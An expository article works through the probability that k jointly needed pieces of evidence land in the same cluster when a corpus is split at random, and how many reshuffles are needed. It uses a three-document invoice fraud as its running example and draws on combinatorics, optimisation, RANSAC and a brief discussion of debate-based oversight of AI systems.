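# The probability that k jointly needed pieces of evidence share a cluster when a corpus is split at random

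## What does it mean for evidence to be needed jointly, and why is it split?

A large body of evidence, such as the files of a fraud investigation or the published studies of a drug, is often more than one reader can take in. The usual remedy is to split it into groups and give each group to a separate reader, who may be a person or an AI system. This works well for many purposes, but it fails when a reader can draw a conclusion only by seeing several particular pieces of evidence together. Whoever splits the evidence rarely knows which pieces belong together and will usually send them to different readers. If the split is random, the chance that k such pieces land in the same one of m equal groups is roughly (1/m)^(k-1). With ten groups, that is about one in ten for two pieces and one in a hundred for three. Splitting the evidence again and rereading it all gives the pieces another chance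 to land in the same group, and much of the subject concerns how many times someone would have to do this.

An *item* is one piece of evidence, the *corpus* is all the items, and a *cluster* is a group of items that one reader sees together.

### A fraud that takes three documents to see

Suppose an investigator holds 1,000 documents about a building company and its suppliers. One is an invoice from a firm called Norvale for a safety inspection carried out in person by its director in Hamburg on 14 May. The invoice does not name the director, but an extract from the company register lists Paul Renner as Norvale's only director. A travel record shows that Renner flew to Lisbon on 12 May and came back on 16 May. With all three documents, the investigator can see that Norvale billed for an inspection that did not take place.

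Any two of the documents are harmless on their own. The invoice and the register extract show who made the inspection, which is not unusual. The register extract and the travel record show only that a company director took a trip. The invoice and the travel record have overlapping dates, but so do many other documents, and nothing in either one connects Renner with Norvale.

A *jointly needed set* is a set of k items that, when read together, support a conclusion that no smaller part of the set supports. Its *order* is k, so the Norvale fraud has order 3.

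Philosophers of argument have a similar idea, which Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, traces to a 1977 textbook by Stephen Thomas. Thomas called premises "linked" when they work together and "convergent" when each is a reason in its own right. As an example of linked premises, Hitchcock gives the argument that Mars has no life because its atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium and would not be if the planet had life. Neither premise supports the conclusion alone. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, quote Trudy Govier's definition, under which linked premises support a conclusion "only when they are taken together" and no single premise gives any support without the others. The definition of a jointly needed set is stricter when k is 3 or more, because it also rules out support from pairs.

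Yu and Zenker argue that the standard tests for telling linked from convergent premises require the analyst to judge the argument's strength first, although the analysis of structure is supposed to come before that judgment. Hitchcock thinks that for some arguments there may be no fact about which kind the premises are. Someone therefore has to supply k for the probability calculations, and its value depends on the reader as well as on the documents. An investigator who already knows that Renner runs Norvale needs only the invoice and the travel record, so for that reader k drops to 2.

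Real cases are usually messier than the Norvale one. The textbook *Intelligence Analysis* gives an example, based on press accounts, from before the attacks of September 11, 2001. European sources had warned that terrorists would try again to destroy the World Trade Center, this time with airliners. Separately, American flying schools had told the FBI about students from the Middle East who paid in cash and wanted to learn to steer heavy aircraft but not to take off or land. The agencies apparently did not share the two items, so nobody could weigh them together. The book uses the term "evidential synergism" for items that mean something quite different in combination. The example is an imperfect jointly needed set of order 2, because the European warning was alarming by itself. But the second item would have made that warning stand out from the many threats that arrive every day, most of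 which come to nothing.

### Evidence that survives any split

Plenty of evidence adds up item by item. If the investigator wants to know how much Norvale billed in total, each reader can sum the invoices in their own cluster, and someone can add the subtotals. The total is the same however the documents are divided.

Corroboration works in much the same way. In *Recurrent Substance-Blind Combinations of Evidence*, a chapter of the same textbook, Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016) use the term for two or more sources that report the same event. Each report is some evidence on its own, so readers in different clusters can pass on what they find, and each finding adds to the case. The chapter mentions one exception, where the sources agreed beforehand on what to report. Spotting that could well require someone to read the reports side by side.

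A conclusion can depend on many items and still be checked when those items are split among readers. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a theoretical paper on checking the arguments of AI systems, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that counts as true if most papers in a field are correct and support it. If an AI system asserts that two thirds of the papers do, and the claim is false, then at least a sixth of all the papers must be misdescribed. A checker who draws one paper at random from the asserted two thirds therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false description. If the system asserts instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, the checker has to go through all 50, since a single error overturns the majority. Ten readers can share this work, with each checking some of the papers and reporting a count.

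Sharing is possible when the readers know in advance what to report. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the example of finding the second smallest number in a long list, where each reader is told to return the two smallest numbers from their part. No such instruction would work in the Norvale case unless somebody already suspected the fraud. Otherwise, the readers would have to report every name, date and journey they came across, which is close to handing over the whole corpus.

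### Why not give everything to one reader?

Time and memory limit a human reader. At ten minutes each, 1,000 documents take about 167 hours to read, which is more than four working weeks. A reader who sees the invoice on the first day has to remember its date when the travel record turns up in the fourth week.

AI systems read faster but have similar limits. A language model takes in text as tokens (short fragments of words), and its context window is the number of tokens it can hold at once. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of 1 million tokens for that model, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same figure for a model from OpenAI. At 5,000 tokens per document, 1,000 documents would fill five such windows. Models also read worse as the window fills. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 26 models from spring 2026 and earlier, and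 found that the overall score fell by 24.3% on average when they raised the maximum input length from 128,000 tokens to 1 million. The best model lost 8.5% and the worst 60.5%. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell fastest on questions that require combining facts from several documents, as jointly needed evidence does. So there is a case for small clusters even when a large one would fit. But according to Xu and colleagues, splitting a long text reduces the errors that grow with length and loses whatever depends on reading across the parts. The loss can be severe. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five AI agents partial views of a story, and no group had a majority for the right answer before the agents talked.

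Another reason for splitting comes from research on how people can supervise AI systems that produce more than anyone can check. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, usually a human, decides which is right. In recursive oversight, AI systems break a claim into smaller and smaller claims until a judge can check one directly. Neither method requires the judge to read everything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a computation of a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits of the record, because one debater writes out every step and the other points to the single step that is wrong. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran reading experiments, reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, in which the judge saw only the passages of an article that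 the debaters chose to quote. Judges did better this way than with no access to the article, but not as well as judges who could read it.

Debate moves the problem of joint reading from the judge to the debaters. A debater can show the judge the invoice, the register extract and the travel record, but only after finding that the three belong together. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes all-powerful debaters, who can do this without difficulty. If the corpus exceeds an actual debater's context window, someone has to split it before the debate begins.

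### The running case and its notation

The standard example from here on is the investigator's corpus of 1,000 documents in 10 clusters of 100. A *split* divides the corpus into clusters so that every item lies in exactly one. A *round* is one split and the reading of all its clusters, and a *reshuffle* is a fresh random split, independent of earlier ones. *Co-location* is the event that all k items of a given set fall in the same cluster in one round.

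| Symbol | Meaning | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| n | items in the corpus | 1,000 |
| m | clusters in a split | 10 |
| s | items per cluster, n/m | 100 |
| k | items in a jointly needed set (its order) | 3 for the Norvale fraud |
| R | number of rounds | to be worked out |
| p | probability of co-location in one round | to be worked out |
| δ | accepted chance that the set or sets in question never met in any round | for example 0.05 |

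The confidence is 1 - δ, so δ = 0.05 means 95% confidence. Readers go through the whole corpus once per round, so after R rounds each item has been read R times. The average number of readings per item is the *replication rate*, a natural measure of how much reading is required.

Having all the needed documents together makes discovery possible but doesn't guarantee it. A tired reader can have all three Norvale documents in one pile and miss the fraud. Calculations that count a set as found once its documents are together therefore overestimate how often actual readers would find it.

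Two pieces of elementary mathematics come up repeatedly. One is C(n,k), pronounced "n choose k", the number of different sets of k items that someone can pick from n. To count the sets of three in the running case, pick a first document (1,000 ways), a second (999) and a third (998). The product is 997,002,000, but it counts each set six times, once for every order in which one could have picked the same three documents. Dividing by 6 gives C(1000,3) = 166,167,000. In general,

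C(n,k) = n × (n-1) × ... × (n-k+1) / (k × (k-1) × ... × 1).

The same corpus contains 499,500 pairs and about 8.25 trillion sets of five. *Intelligence Analysis* counts combinations of every size from two upward with the formula 2^n - (n+1), which is the number of possible selections, 2^n, minus the empty selection and the n single items. Ten items yield 1,013 combinations, and 100 items about 1.27 × 10^30. The book concludes that nobody could examine them all and that analysts must use experience and imagination to choose which to try. That is true if analysts examine combinations one at a time. But a reader with a cluster of 100 documents has every pair and triple within it in view at once, so the number of readings can be far smaller than the number of combinations.

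The other piece is independence. Two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the chance of the other, and the chance of both is then the product of their separate chances. A die shows a six with probability 1/6, so two dice both show sixes with probability 1/36. Reshuffles are independent by construction. If the Norvale documents have failed to share a cluster in ten rounds, their chance of sharing one in the eleventh is the same as in the first. The places of documents within a single round are not quite independent, because clusters have a fixed size. Once the invoice is in a cluster of 100, only 99 places there remain for the other 999 documents.

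The subject comes down to three questions. What is the probability p that k given items share a cluster in one round? How many rounds does it take for those items to share a cluster at least once with confidence 1 - δ? And how many does it take to reach *full coverage*, when all C(n,k) sets of k items have each shared a cluster at least once?

A random split treats all sets of three documents alike. If the corpus contains one fraud of order 3, the number of rounds that would probably bring the Norvale documents together is therefore just as likely to bring together the right three, even if the investigator doesn't know which they are. Full coverage is needed only to ensure that no set of three went unread, which is much harder because there are 166,167,000 such sets.

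## What is the chance that k given items land in the same cluster in one random split?

Suppose the investigator rolls a ten-sided die for each of the 1,000 documents and puts the document in the cluster with that number. The Norvale invoice can go anywhere. The register extract then has a 1 in 10 chance of following it into the same cluster, and so does the travel record. The rolls are independent, so all three documents meet with probability 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. With m clusters and k items, the first item is free and each of the other k - 1 has to follow it:

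p = (1/m)^(k-1), also written m^-(k-1).

The exponent is k - 1 rather than k because the documents can meet in any cluster. If they had to meet in one particular cluster, such as the one that goes to the most experienced reader, the invoice would have to land there too, and the chance would drop to 1 in 1,000. Omidvar, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperative Co-evolution for Large Scale Optimization Through More frequent Random Grouping*, derive the formula by starting with one particular group. They study optimisation problems with so many variables that an algorithm has to handle them in groups, and they want variables that affect one another to end up in the same group. With m groups, the chance that v variables all land in one particular group is 1/m^v. This could happen in any of the m groups, so the chance that they land together is m/m^v = 1/m^(v-1). The paper's example uses the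 same numbers as the running case, 1,000 variables in 10 groups, and the formula is the first step of its theorem on repeated regrouping.

Each additional item divides p by m, so the number of clusters matters more for large sets of items than for small ones. Doubling the number of clusters from 10 to 20 halves the chance for a pair but divides the chance for a set of five by 16.

### Clusters of equal size

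The die produces clusters of uneven size. Most will have between 90 and 110 documents, and the largest of the ten will typically have about 115. To get exactly 100 in each, the investigator can shuffle the documents and cut the pile into ten equal parts. This makes p slightly smaller, because each item placed in a cluster leaves one fewer place there for the others.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows a way to calculate this, using the chance that each of four bridge players gets exactly one ace when 52 cards are dealt into hands of 13. Imagine 52 slots, 13 for each player, and put the aces into random free slots before any other card. The first ace can go anywhere. Of the 51 slots left, 39 belong to players without an ace, so the second ace goes to a new player with probability 39/51. The third does so with probability 26/50 and the fourth with probability 13/49, and the product is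 about 0.105. Placing the aces first doesn't change the result because every allocation of cards to slots is still equally likely.

The same steps give the chance that one player gets all four aces. After the first ace is placed, 12 of the 51 free slots are in the same hand, then 11 of 50, then 10 of 49. The product is about 0.0106. If each ace were assigned to a player independently, the chance would be (1/4)^3, or about 0.0156.

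For the Norvale documents, the invoice takes one slot and leaves 999, of which 99 are in its cluster. If the register extract gets one of those, 98 of the remaining 998 slots will do for the travel record. So p = 99/999 × 98/998, or about 0.00973. For clusters of s items in general,

p = (s-1)/(n-1) × (s-2)/(n-2) × ... × (s-k+1)/(n-k+1),

which is the product of (s-i)/(n-i) for i = 1 to k - 1.

One can also get p by counting. A cluster of s items contains C(s,k) sets of k, so a split puts m × C(s,k) sets together, out of C(n,k) in the whole corpus. A random split treats all sets of k alike, and the chance for any given one is therefore

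p = m × C(s,k) / C(n,k).

In the running example, each cluster contains 161,700 sets of three, so the ten clusters contain 1,617,000 of the corpus's 166,167,000 sets, which is again 0.973%. The two formulas are equal because cancelling the common factor in m × C(s,k)/C(n,k) leaves m × s/n times the product above, and m × s/n is 1.

When k is at least 2 and there is more than one cluster, the exact probability is below (1/m)^(k-1). Each factor (s-i)/(n-i) is smaller than s/n, which is 1/m, because removing i places takes a larger fraction of one cluster than of the whole corpus. (Algebraically, n(s-i) < s(n-i) reduces to s < n.) If s is less than k, one of the factors is zero and so is the probability, since k items can't fit in one cluster.

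| k | Approximation, (1/m)^(k-1) | Exact p, 10 clusters of 100 | On average, one split in | Exact value is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0991 | 10.1 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.00973 | 103 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.000947 | 1,056 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0000913 | 10,958 | 8.7% |

For most purposes the approximation is good enough here. Its relative error is roughly k(k-1)/2 × (1/s - 1/n) as long as that number is small, so the error depends mainly on how k compares with the size of a cluster. The error can be large when clusters are small. If the investigator has only 100 documents and splits them into 10 clusters of 10, the approximation for four documents is still 0.001, because m is still 10. The exact value is 9/99 × 8/98 × 7/97, or about 0.00054. Four given documents therefore share a cluster on average once in 1,867 splits, while the approximation gives once in 1,000.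 With 30 documents in 10 clusters of three, the approximation is again 0.001, but the true chance is zero because a cluster of three can't hold four documents.

### Clusters of unequal size

Let q_1, q_2, ..., q_m be the shares of the corpus that go to each cluster, so that a cluster of 370 documents out of 1,000 has a share of 0.37. If items land independently in proportion to these shares, all k of them land in cluster j with probability q_j^k. Adding up over the clusters gives

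p = q_1^k + q_2^k + ... + q_m^k.

With fixed cluster sizes s_1 to s_m, the exact probability is the sum of the C(s_j,k) divided by C(n,k). This formula also works when the corpus doesn't divide evenly. For 1,003 documents in seven clusters of 100 and three of 101, p for three documents differs from the value in the table only in the sixth decimal place.

The sum of powers also appears in ecology. In *The coupon collector urn model with unequal probabilities in ecology and evolution*, Zoroa, Lesigne and colleagues (2016) model parasitic wasps that lay eggs one at a time in caterpillars, some of which are easier to find than others. They derive the probability that the eggs are spread over a given number of caterpillars. When that number is one, their formula reduces to raising each caterpillar's probability of receiving an egg to the power of the number of eggs, then adding the results.

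For k of 2 or more, p is smallest when all the shares are equal. This is a special case of a theorem that Wong and Yue proved in 1973 and that Malinovsky (2025), in *A Note on a Recent Conjecture in Mathematics Magazine*, uses to settle a conjecture about balls dropped into boxes. One list of shares is more concentrated than another if its largest share is at least as large, its two largest shares together are at least as large, and so on down the list. By the theorem, the more concentrated list gives at least as high a chance that the items land in no more than t clusters, for any t. When t = 1, this chance is p. Equal shares are the least concentrated, so they give the lowest p.

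This is because enlarging a cluster raises its contribution by more than shrinking another one lowers it. Suppose the investigator makes one cluster of 370 documents and nine of 70. The chance that the three Norvale documents land in the same cluster is then 0.37^3 + 9 × 0.07^3, or about 0.054, more than five times the chance with equal clusters. The large cluster contributes 0.051 of that total.

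The probability can also depend on how the unevenness is distributed across clusters. A split into five clusters of 190 documents and five of 10 has the same variance in cluster size as a split into one of 370 and nine of 70. Two given documents share a cluster with probability 0.18 in both splits, but three given documents do so with probability 0.034 in the first and 0.054 in the second. Zoroa and colleagues similarly point out that comparing variances is not enough to tell in which of two populations the wasps will reach new hosts faster, although ecologists generally assume it is.

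Making the clusters more uneven raises p, which reaches 1 when one cluster holds the whole corpus, but no cluster can be larger than its reader can handle. If no reader can take more than 100 documents, ten clusters of 100 are the only way to divide 1,000 documents among ten readers. If readers can take 370, the investigator should fill as many clusters as possible to that limit. With two clusters of 370 and one of 260, the Norvale documents land together with probability 0.118, more than twice the chance with one large cluster and nine small ones.

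If no cluster's share q_j exceeds c, then q_j^k is at most c^(k-1) × q_j for every cluster, and because the shares add up to 1, p is at most c^(k-1). Equal clusters that are all filled to capacity reach this limit, apart from the small correction for fixed sizes. The gain therefore comes from having readers who can take in more, and uneven sizes add nothing once every reader has as much as they can handle. An uneven split does make sense when readers' capacities differ, for example when an investigator has one AI system that can read 370 documents and nine people who can read 70 each.

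The limit also explains the small gap between rolling a die and cutting a shuffled pile. The die gives a slightly higher p, exactly (1/m)^(k-1) on average, because some of its clusters have more than 100 documents, and those raise p by more than the smaller clusters lower it. Readers with a firm limit of 100 documents couldn't use the die.

### When only some of the items meet

When jointly needed items don't all land in the same cluster, some of them may still share one. For the three Norvale documents and ten equally likely clusters, the chance that all three land in different clusters is 0.72, the chance that exactly two share a cluster is 0.27, and the chance that all three share one (co-location) is 0.01.

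Larger sets can break up in more ways. The number of ways to divide k items into t non-empty groups, when the groups have no names or order, is a Stirling number of the second kind, written S(k,t). Four items, for example, form two groups in seven ways. Four of these leave one item alone and put the other three together, and three make two pairs, so S(4,2) = 7. Weisstein, in *Classical Occupancy Problem*, gives the chance that k items occupy exactly t of m clusters as

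C(m,t) × t! × S(k,t) / m^k.

The first factor is the number of ways to choose which t clusters are occupied. S(k,t) is the number of ways to divide the k items into t groups, and t! is the number of ways to assign those groups to the chosen clusters. The denominator is the number of ways to assign k items to m clusters without restriction, which is 10,000 when k = 4 and m = 10.

| Clusters occupied by the four items | Ways to form the groups, S(4,t) | Ways to place the groups in clusters | Probability |
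|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5,040 | 0.504 |
| 3 | 6 | 720 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 7 | 90 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.001 |

Fixing the cluster size at 100 changes these figures only slightly, the first to 0.507 and the last to 0.00095. Weisstein also gives the average number of occupied clusters, m × [1 - (1 - 1/m)^k], which is 3.44 for four items in ten clusters. The Stirling numbers become enormous for large k and m, and *The Classical Occupancy Distribution* (O'Neill, 2021) gives an algorithm that computes large blocks of these probabilities using their logarithms.

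Exactly three of the four items share a cluster much more often than all four do. The 0.063 probability that the items occupy exactly two clusters is the sum of 0.027 for two pairs and 0.036 for three items together with the fourth elsewhere. So for every split in which all four items share a cluster, there are on average 36 in which exactly three do.

A near miss is useless when the evidence is jointly needed in the strict sense. When the need is less strict, three documents might look odd enough that a reader searches for a fourth, and p then understates the chance of discovery. Counting on this would be risky. Two of the three Norvale documents land together in about a quarter of all splits, but no pair of them would give a reader a reason to look further.

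### The chance for some set is much higher

A coincidence is more likely in the birthday problem than here because any pair of people can match. If days are the clusters, so that m = 365, two given people share a birthday with probability 1 in 365. But a group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, and DasGupta (2005) shows in a review, *The matching, birthday and the strong birthday problem*, that the chance of at least one shared birthday is 0.507.

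It takes far more people to make a birthday shared by three or more likely than one shared by two. Among 23 people, the chance that some three share a birthday is 0.013, according to DasGupta, and it takes 88 people to raise it above one half. MathWorld gives 187 people as the corresponding number for four sharing a birthday and 313 for five. A shared birthday is more likely when some days are more common than others, just as items are more likely to share a cluster when cluster sizes are uneven. DasGupta describes a version in which the frequencies of the 365 days are random, with every possible list of frequencies equally likely. In that version, 17 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

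The link between the two probabilities is the expected number of sets that meet, which is the number of sets of k multiplied by p. For 23 people and pairs it is 253/365, or about 0.69. If meetings are rare and roughly independent, the chance that no set meets is close to e raised to minus this number, here 0.50. Gravner and Sivakoff (2015), in *Bootstrap percolation on products of cycles and complete graphs*, prove a result of this type for any k. With N people and d days, the chance that no k people share a birthday is approximately

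exp(-N^k / (k! × d^(k-1))),

provided that N^(k+1) is much smaller than d^k. For pairs among 23 people this puts the chance of a shared birthday at 0.516, close to the true 0.507. For threes among 88 people it gives 0.57 instead of 0.51. The condition fails there, since 88^4 is larger than 365^3. Sets of three also overlap, so when four people share a birthday they account for four sets of three at once, and the average goes up without a matching rise in the chance of having any such set.

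When a corpus is split into clusters, some set of k items is usually certain to land in the same cluster. For example, if 21 documents are divided among ten clusters, at least one cluster must get three or more, because two in each would account for only 20. Splitting 1,000 documents into ten clusters of 100 puts 1,617,000 sets of three together in every round, but almost all of them are irrelevant. The chance that the three documents the investigator needs land in the same cluster is 0.00973.

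The two probabilities are easy to confuse when a corpus contains many things worth finding. Suppose it holds 100 separate frauds of order 3, with no documents in common. Each fraud has less than a 1 in 100 chance of having its documents brought together in one round. On average, a round does this for 0.97 of the frauds, and if the frauds are treated as independent, the chance that it does so for at least one is about 62%. An investigator who finds a fraud in the first round might wrongly conclude that a single random split works, when about 99 frauds have probably gone unseen.

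### A different meaning of "random partition"

Mathematicians who write about random set partitions often mean something other than a split into m clusters. They take every possible way of dividing n items, into any number of clusters of any sizes, and choose one of these at random with equal probability. The number of ways is the Bell number B(n). To count those in which k given items are together, glue the k items into one. This leaves n - k + 1 objects to divide freely, so

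p = B(n-k+1) / B(n).

Three items a, b and c have five partitions. Items a and b share a cluster in two of them (all three in one cluster, or c on its own). The formula gives B(2)/B(3) = 2/5.

For a large corpus, this model produces many small clusters. Pittel (2000), in *Where the Typical Set Partitions Meet and Join*, puts the typical number of clusters at about n/log n. *Independent Process Approximations for Random Combinatorial Structures* (2013) shows that the size of the cluster containing a given item approximately follows a Poisson distribution with parameter x, where x × e^x = n. For 1,000 documents, x is about 5.2, and the chance that three given documents share a cluster is about 1 in 36,000, compared with 1 in 103 for ten clusters of 100. Results about uniformly random partitions therefore don't apply when an investigator fixes the number of clusters in advance.

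## How many reshuffles make it likely that one particular set has met?

One random split brings the three Norvale documents together with a probability of about 0.01, so it fails 99 times in 100. A second, independent split fails just as often, and both fail with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. After R rounds, the chance that the documents still haven't met is 0.99^R. In general, the chance of at least one meeting in R rounds is

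1 - (1-p)^R.

To reach confidence 1 - δ, the investigator needs (1-p)^R to be no more than δ. Taking logarithms gives R × ln(1-p) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1-p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

R ≥ ln δ / ln(1-p).

When p is small, ln(1-p) is very close to -p, so R has to be roughly ln(1/δ)/p. With p = (1/m)^(k-1), this becomes

R ≈ m^(k-1) × ln(1/δ).

For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. Getting three particular documents into the same one of ten clusters therefore takes about 3 × 100 = 300 rounds, and the unrounded formula gives 299. Those 299 rounds require 299,000 document readings, or nearly 50,000 hours at ten minutes each.

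| k | Average wait (rounds) | Median wait | Rounds for 95% | Rounds for 99% | Rounds for 95%, exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 | 29 |
| 3 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 | 307 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,163 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 32,827 |

All columns assume ten clusters. The last column uses the exact probability for clusters of 100 documents, and the others use (1/m)^(k-1). Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of rounds by 2.3, while adding one more item multiplies it by about ten.

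The average wait for the first meeting is 1/p rounds. To see why, call the average E. The investigator always runs one round, and with probability 1-p is then back where they started, so E = 1 + (1-p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The median, the point by which half of all investigators would have succeeded, is only about 0.69/p, because a minority of very long waits pulls the average up.

In 100 rounds, the Norvale documents meet once on average, but the chance that they meet at least once is only 63%. The chance of no meeting is 37%, of exactly one 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. For any small p, 1/p rounds give nearly the same 63% chance, because the chance of no meeting, (1-p)^(1/p), is then close to 1/e, or 0.37.

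### Random grouping in optimisation

Researchers in large-scale optimisation, who split variables into groups much as the investigator splits documents, have published this calculation. Their evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, alter them at random and retain the better ones, working on one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed. Variables interact when the best value of one depends on the value of another, and interacting variables in different groups can block each other's improvement.

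In *Large scale evolutionary optimization using cooperative coevolution*, Yang, Tang and Yao (2008) proposed regrouping the variables at random in every round. They calculated that, with 1,000 variables in ten groups, two given variables have a 0.9948 probability of sharing a group at least once in 50 rounds and a 0.9662 probability of doing so at least twice. They concluded that random grouping captures interactions between variables quite effectively with little knowledge of the problem.

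That conclusion depends on the interactions being between pairs. Omidvar and colleagues extended the theorem to any number of variables. If X is the number of rounds in which k given items meet, then the chance of at least j meetings in R rounds is

P(X ≥ j) = the sum, for i = j to R, of C(R,i) × p^i × (1-p)^(R-i), with p = (1/m)^(k-1).

Each term is the chance of exactly i meetings. C(R,i) counts the ways to choose the rounds in which they happen, and the powers give the probability of each choice. For j = 1, the sum reduces to 1 - (1-p)^R. With four variables, ten groups and 50 rounds, the probability is 0.0488. (The paper's text has "10 interacting variables" here, but the calculation is for four.) So 50 rounds are very unlikely to bring a set of four together, though they are almost certain to bring a pair together.

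Omidvar and colleagues responded by regrouping more often. The original algorithm worked on each group for many steps before reshuffling. Theirs took only one, allowing thousands of regroupings with the same amount of computation. In *Cooperative Co-evolution with Delta Grouping for Large Scale Non-separable Function Optimization*, Omidvar, Li and Yao compared 50 rounds with 10,000 and found that 200 times more rounds allowed only about two more variables to meet with the same probability. This is because each additional variable divides p by 10, so 200 times more rounds allow log10(200), or 2.3, more variables. They judged even 10,000 rounds insufficient for more than seven variables to meet once, and turned to grouping variables by their observed behaviour instead.

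More frequent regrouping improved results in most of Omidvar and colleagues' tests. The fairest comparison is with a version of the algorithm that regrouped 50 times but was otherwise identical. On problems with 1,000 variables, frequent regrouping gave better average results on six of seven test functions, compared with five at 500 variables and four at 100. The exception at 1,000 variables was the Rastrigin function, where the average error was 245 with frequent regrouping and 7.7 with 50 regroupings. That function's variables don't interact, so regrouping couldn't help by putting interacting variables in the same group. But the sphere function's variables don't interact either, and frequent regrouping did better there, although both errors were practically zero. Some of the benefit may therefore come from switching between groups more often rather than from grouping interacting variables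 together.

In *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a language model by splitting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) into four equal random groups, with a fresh split at every training step. In 16 steps, their method achieved 92% of the accuracy gain of a standard method that needs far more memory, compared with 67% for the same kind of search without groups. This comparison measures the benefit of splitting, not of reshuffling. By the formula, two given parameters share a group at least once in 16 steps with probability 0.99, three with probability 0.64 and four with probability 0.22.

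### Too few rounds

Omidvar and colleagues assume in their proof that variables are assigned to groups independently, but their groups have a fixed size. The true probability for four variables in 50 rounds is therefore 0.0463, not 0.0488.

The same approximation has caused trouble in computer vision. RANSAC, which Fischler and Bolles published in 1981, fits a shape such as a line to data in which many points are wrong. It repeatedly draws a few points at random, fits the shape to them, and counts how many other points agree. It needs at least one draw with only good points, and the number of draws is again ln δ / ln(1-p), where p is now the chance that all the points in a draw are good. Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, point out that the usual calculation of p treats the points as independent, although each good point drawn leaves fewer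 good ones behind. This makes p too high, so the program stops too early. When they fitted ellipses, which takes five points, to 100 points of which a fifth were good, using the exact probability led to 49% more draws. For lines through 50 points of which half were good, the difference was only 0.8%. Only two of the 22 open-source projects they list use the exact probability.

The relative error in p is the same as for clusters of fixed size if the number of good points equals the size of a cluster. In the earlier case of four documents in a corpus of 100, split into ten clusters of 10, the approximation gives 2,995 rounds for 95% confidence. The actual chance of a meeting in that many rounds is 80%, and reaching 95% takes 5,593. Aiming for a higher confidence with the wrong p is a poor remedy because, as Schönberger and colleagues found, it wastes time on the easy cases, where the approximation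 was already accurate.

### Readers who miss things

So far, a meeting has counted as a discovery. Suppose instead that a reader who has all k documents in their cluster notices the connection with probability r, independently each time. A round then leads to discovery with probability r × p, and

R ≥ ln δ / ln(1 - rp), or roughly m^(k-1) × ln(1/δ) / r.

A reader who notices half the time needs about twice as many rounds, 598 instead of 299 for the Norvale fraud.

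This also changes how much the investigator can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose they initially thought there was a 50% chance of a fraud of order 3, and that there was at most one. After 299 rounds without a discovery, the probability of a fraud falls to about 5% if readers never miss one, but only to 18% if they miss half.

When readers can miss a connection, a second split improves the chance of discovery more than giving each cluster to a second reader, for the same effort. With r = 0.5, at least one of two independent readers of the same cluster notices with probability 0.75, so a second reader raises the chance of discovery from one split from 0.5p to 0.75p. A second split raises it to almost p. The second reader helps only if the documents are already together, which they usually aren't.

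Omidvar and colleagues got more regroupings by spending less time on each group. The investigator could do the same by asking readers to skim. Reading twice as fast allows twice as many rounds, which helps as long as r falls by less than half. For jointly needed evidence, r could easily fall by more, since the clue may be a single date in a document that looks routine.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that misses are independent. A language model that fails to connect an inspection date with a travel record may fail every time it sees the two together. If r is 0.5 because readers always notice half of all frauds and never notice the other half, the chance of discovery can't exceed 50% however many rounds they complete. Smaller differences between frauds reduce the chance of discovery less, but the hard ones still need far more rounds than the average r implies. Changing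 readers or models between rounds helps if they miss different frauds.

Readers may also see connections that aren't there. If one cluster in 100 produces a false lead, 299 rounds of ten clusters will produce about 30, and someone has to check each one.

### When one meeting is not enough

An investigator might not trust a suspicion until two readers have raised it in separate rounds. The binomial formula gives the number of rounds this requires. With three documents, ten clusters and readers who never miss, a 95% chance of at least one meeting takes 299 rounds, at least two takes 473, and at least three takes 628.

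Planning for a second meeting adds only 174 rounds to the 299 planned for the first, because 299 rounds already allow for bad luck. With ordinary luck, the documents will have met more than once by then. The average wait, by contrast, grows by 100 rounds with each meeting, from 100 for the first to 200 for the second and 300 for the third.

### When several sets would do

Norvale may have billed for five inspections that never took place, each with its own invoice and travel record. The investigator needs only one of them to expose the fraud. If any one of *a* sets of *k* documents would be enough, and the sets overlap little, the chance of success in a round is about *a* × *p*, where *p* is the chance for a single set, as long as the product is small. The number of rounds needed then falls by a factor of about *a*. With five false inspections, it takes 60 rounds instead of 299 to reach a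 95% chance of success. The register extract belongs to all five sets, but this makes no difference when documents are assigned to clusters independently, because each pair of invoice and travel record has its own 1 in 100 chance of joining the extract, whichever cluster it is in.

Other kinds of overlap do matter. Suppose there is only one false inspection, but three different documents show that Renner runs Norvale. There are then three sufficient sets, all containing the same invoice and travel record. Those two have to meet, which has probability 0.1, and at least one of the three documents has to be with them, which has probability 1 - 0.9^3, or 0.271. The product is 0.0271, slightly less than three times 0.01, so 95% confidence takes 110 rounds. Even with a hundred documents naming Renner, it would take at least 29 rounds, the number needed for the invoice and the travel record to meet.

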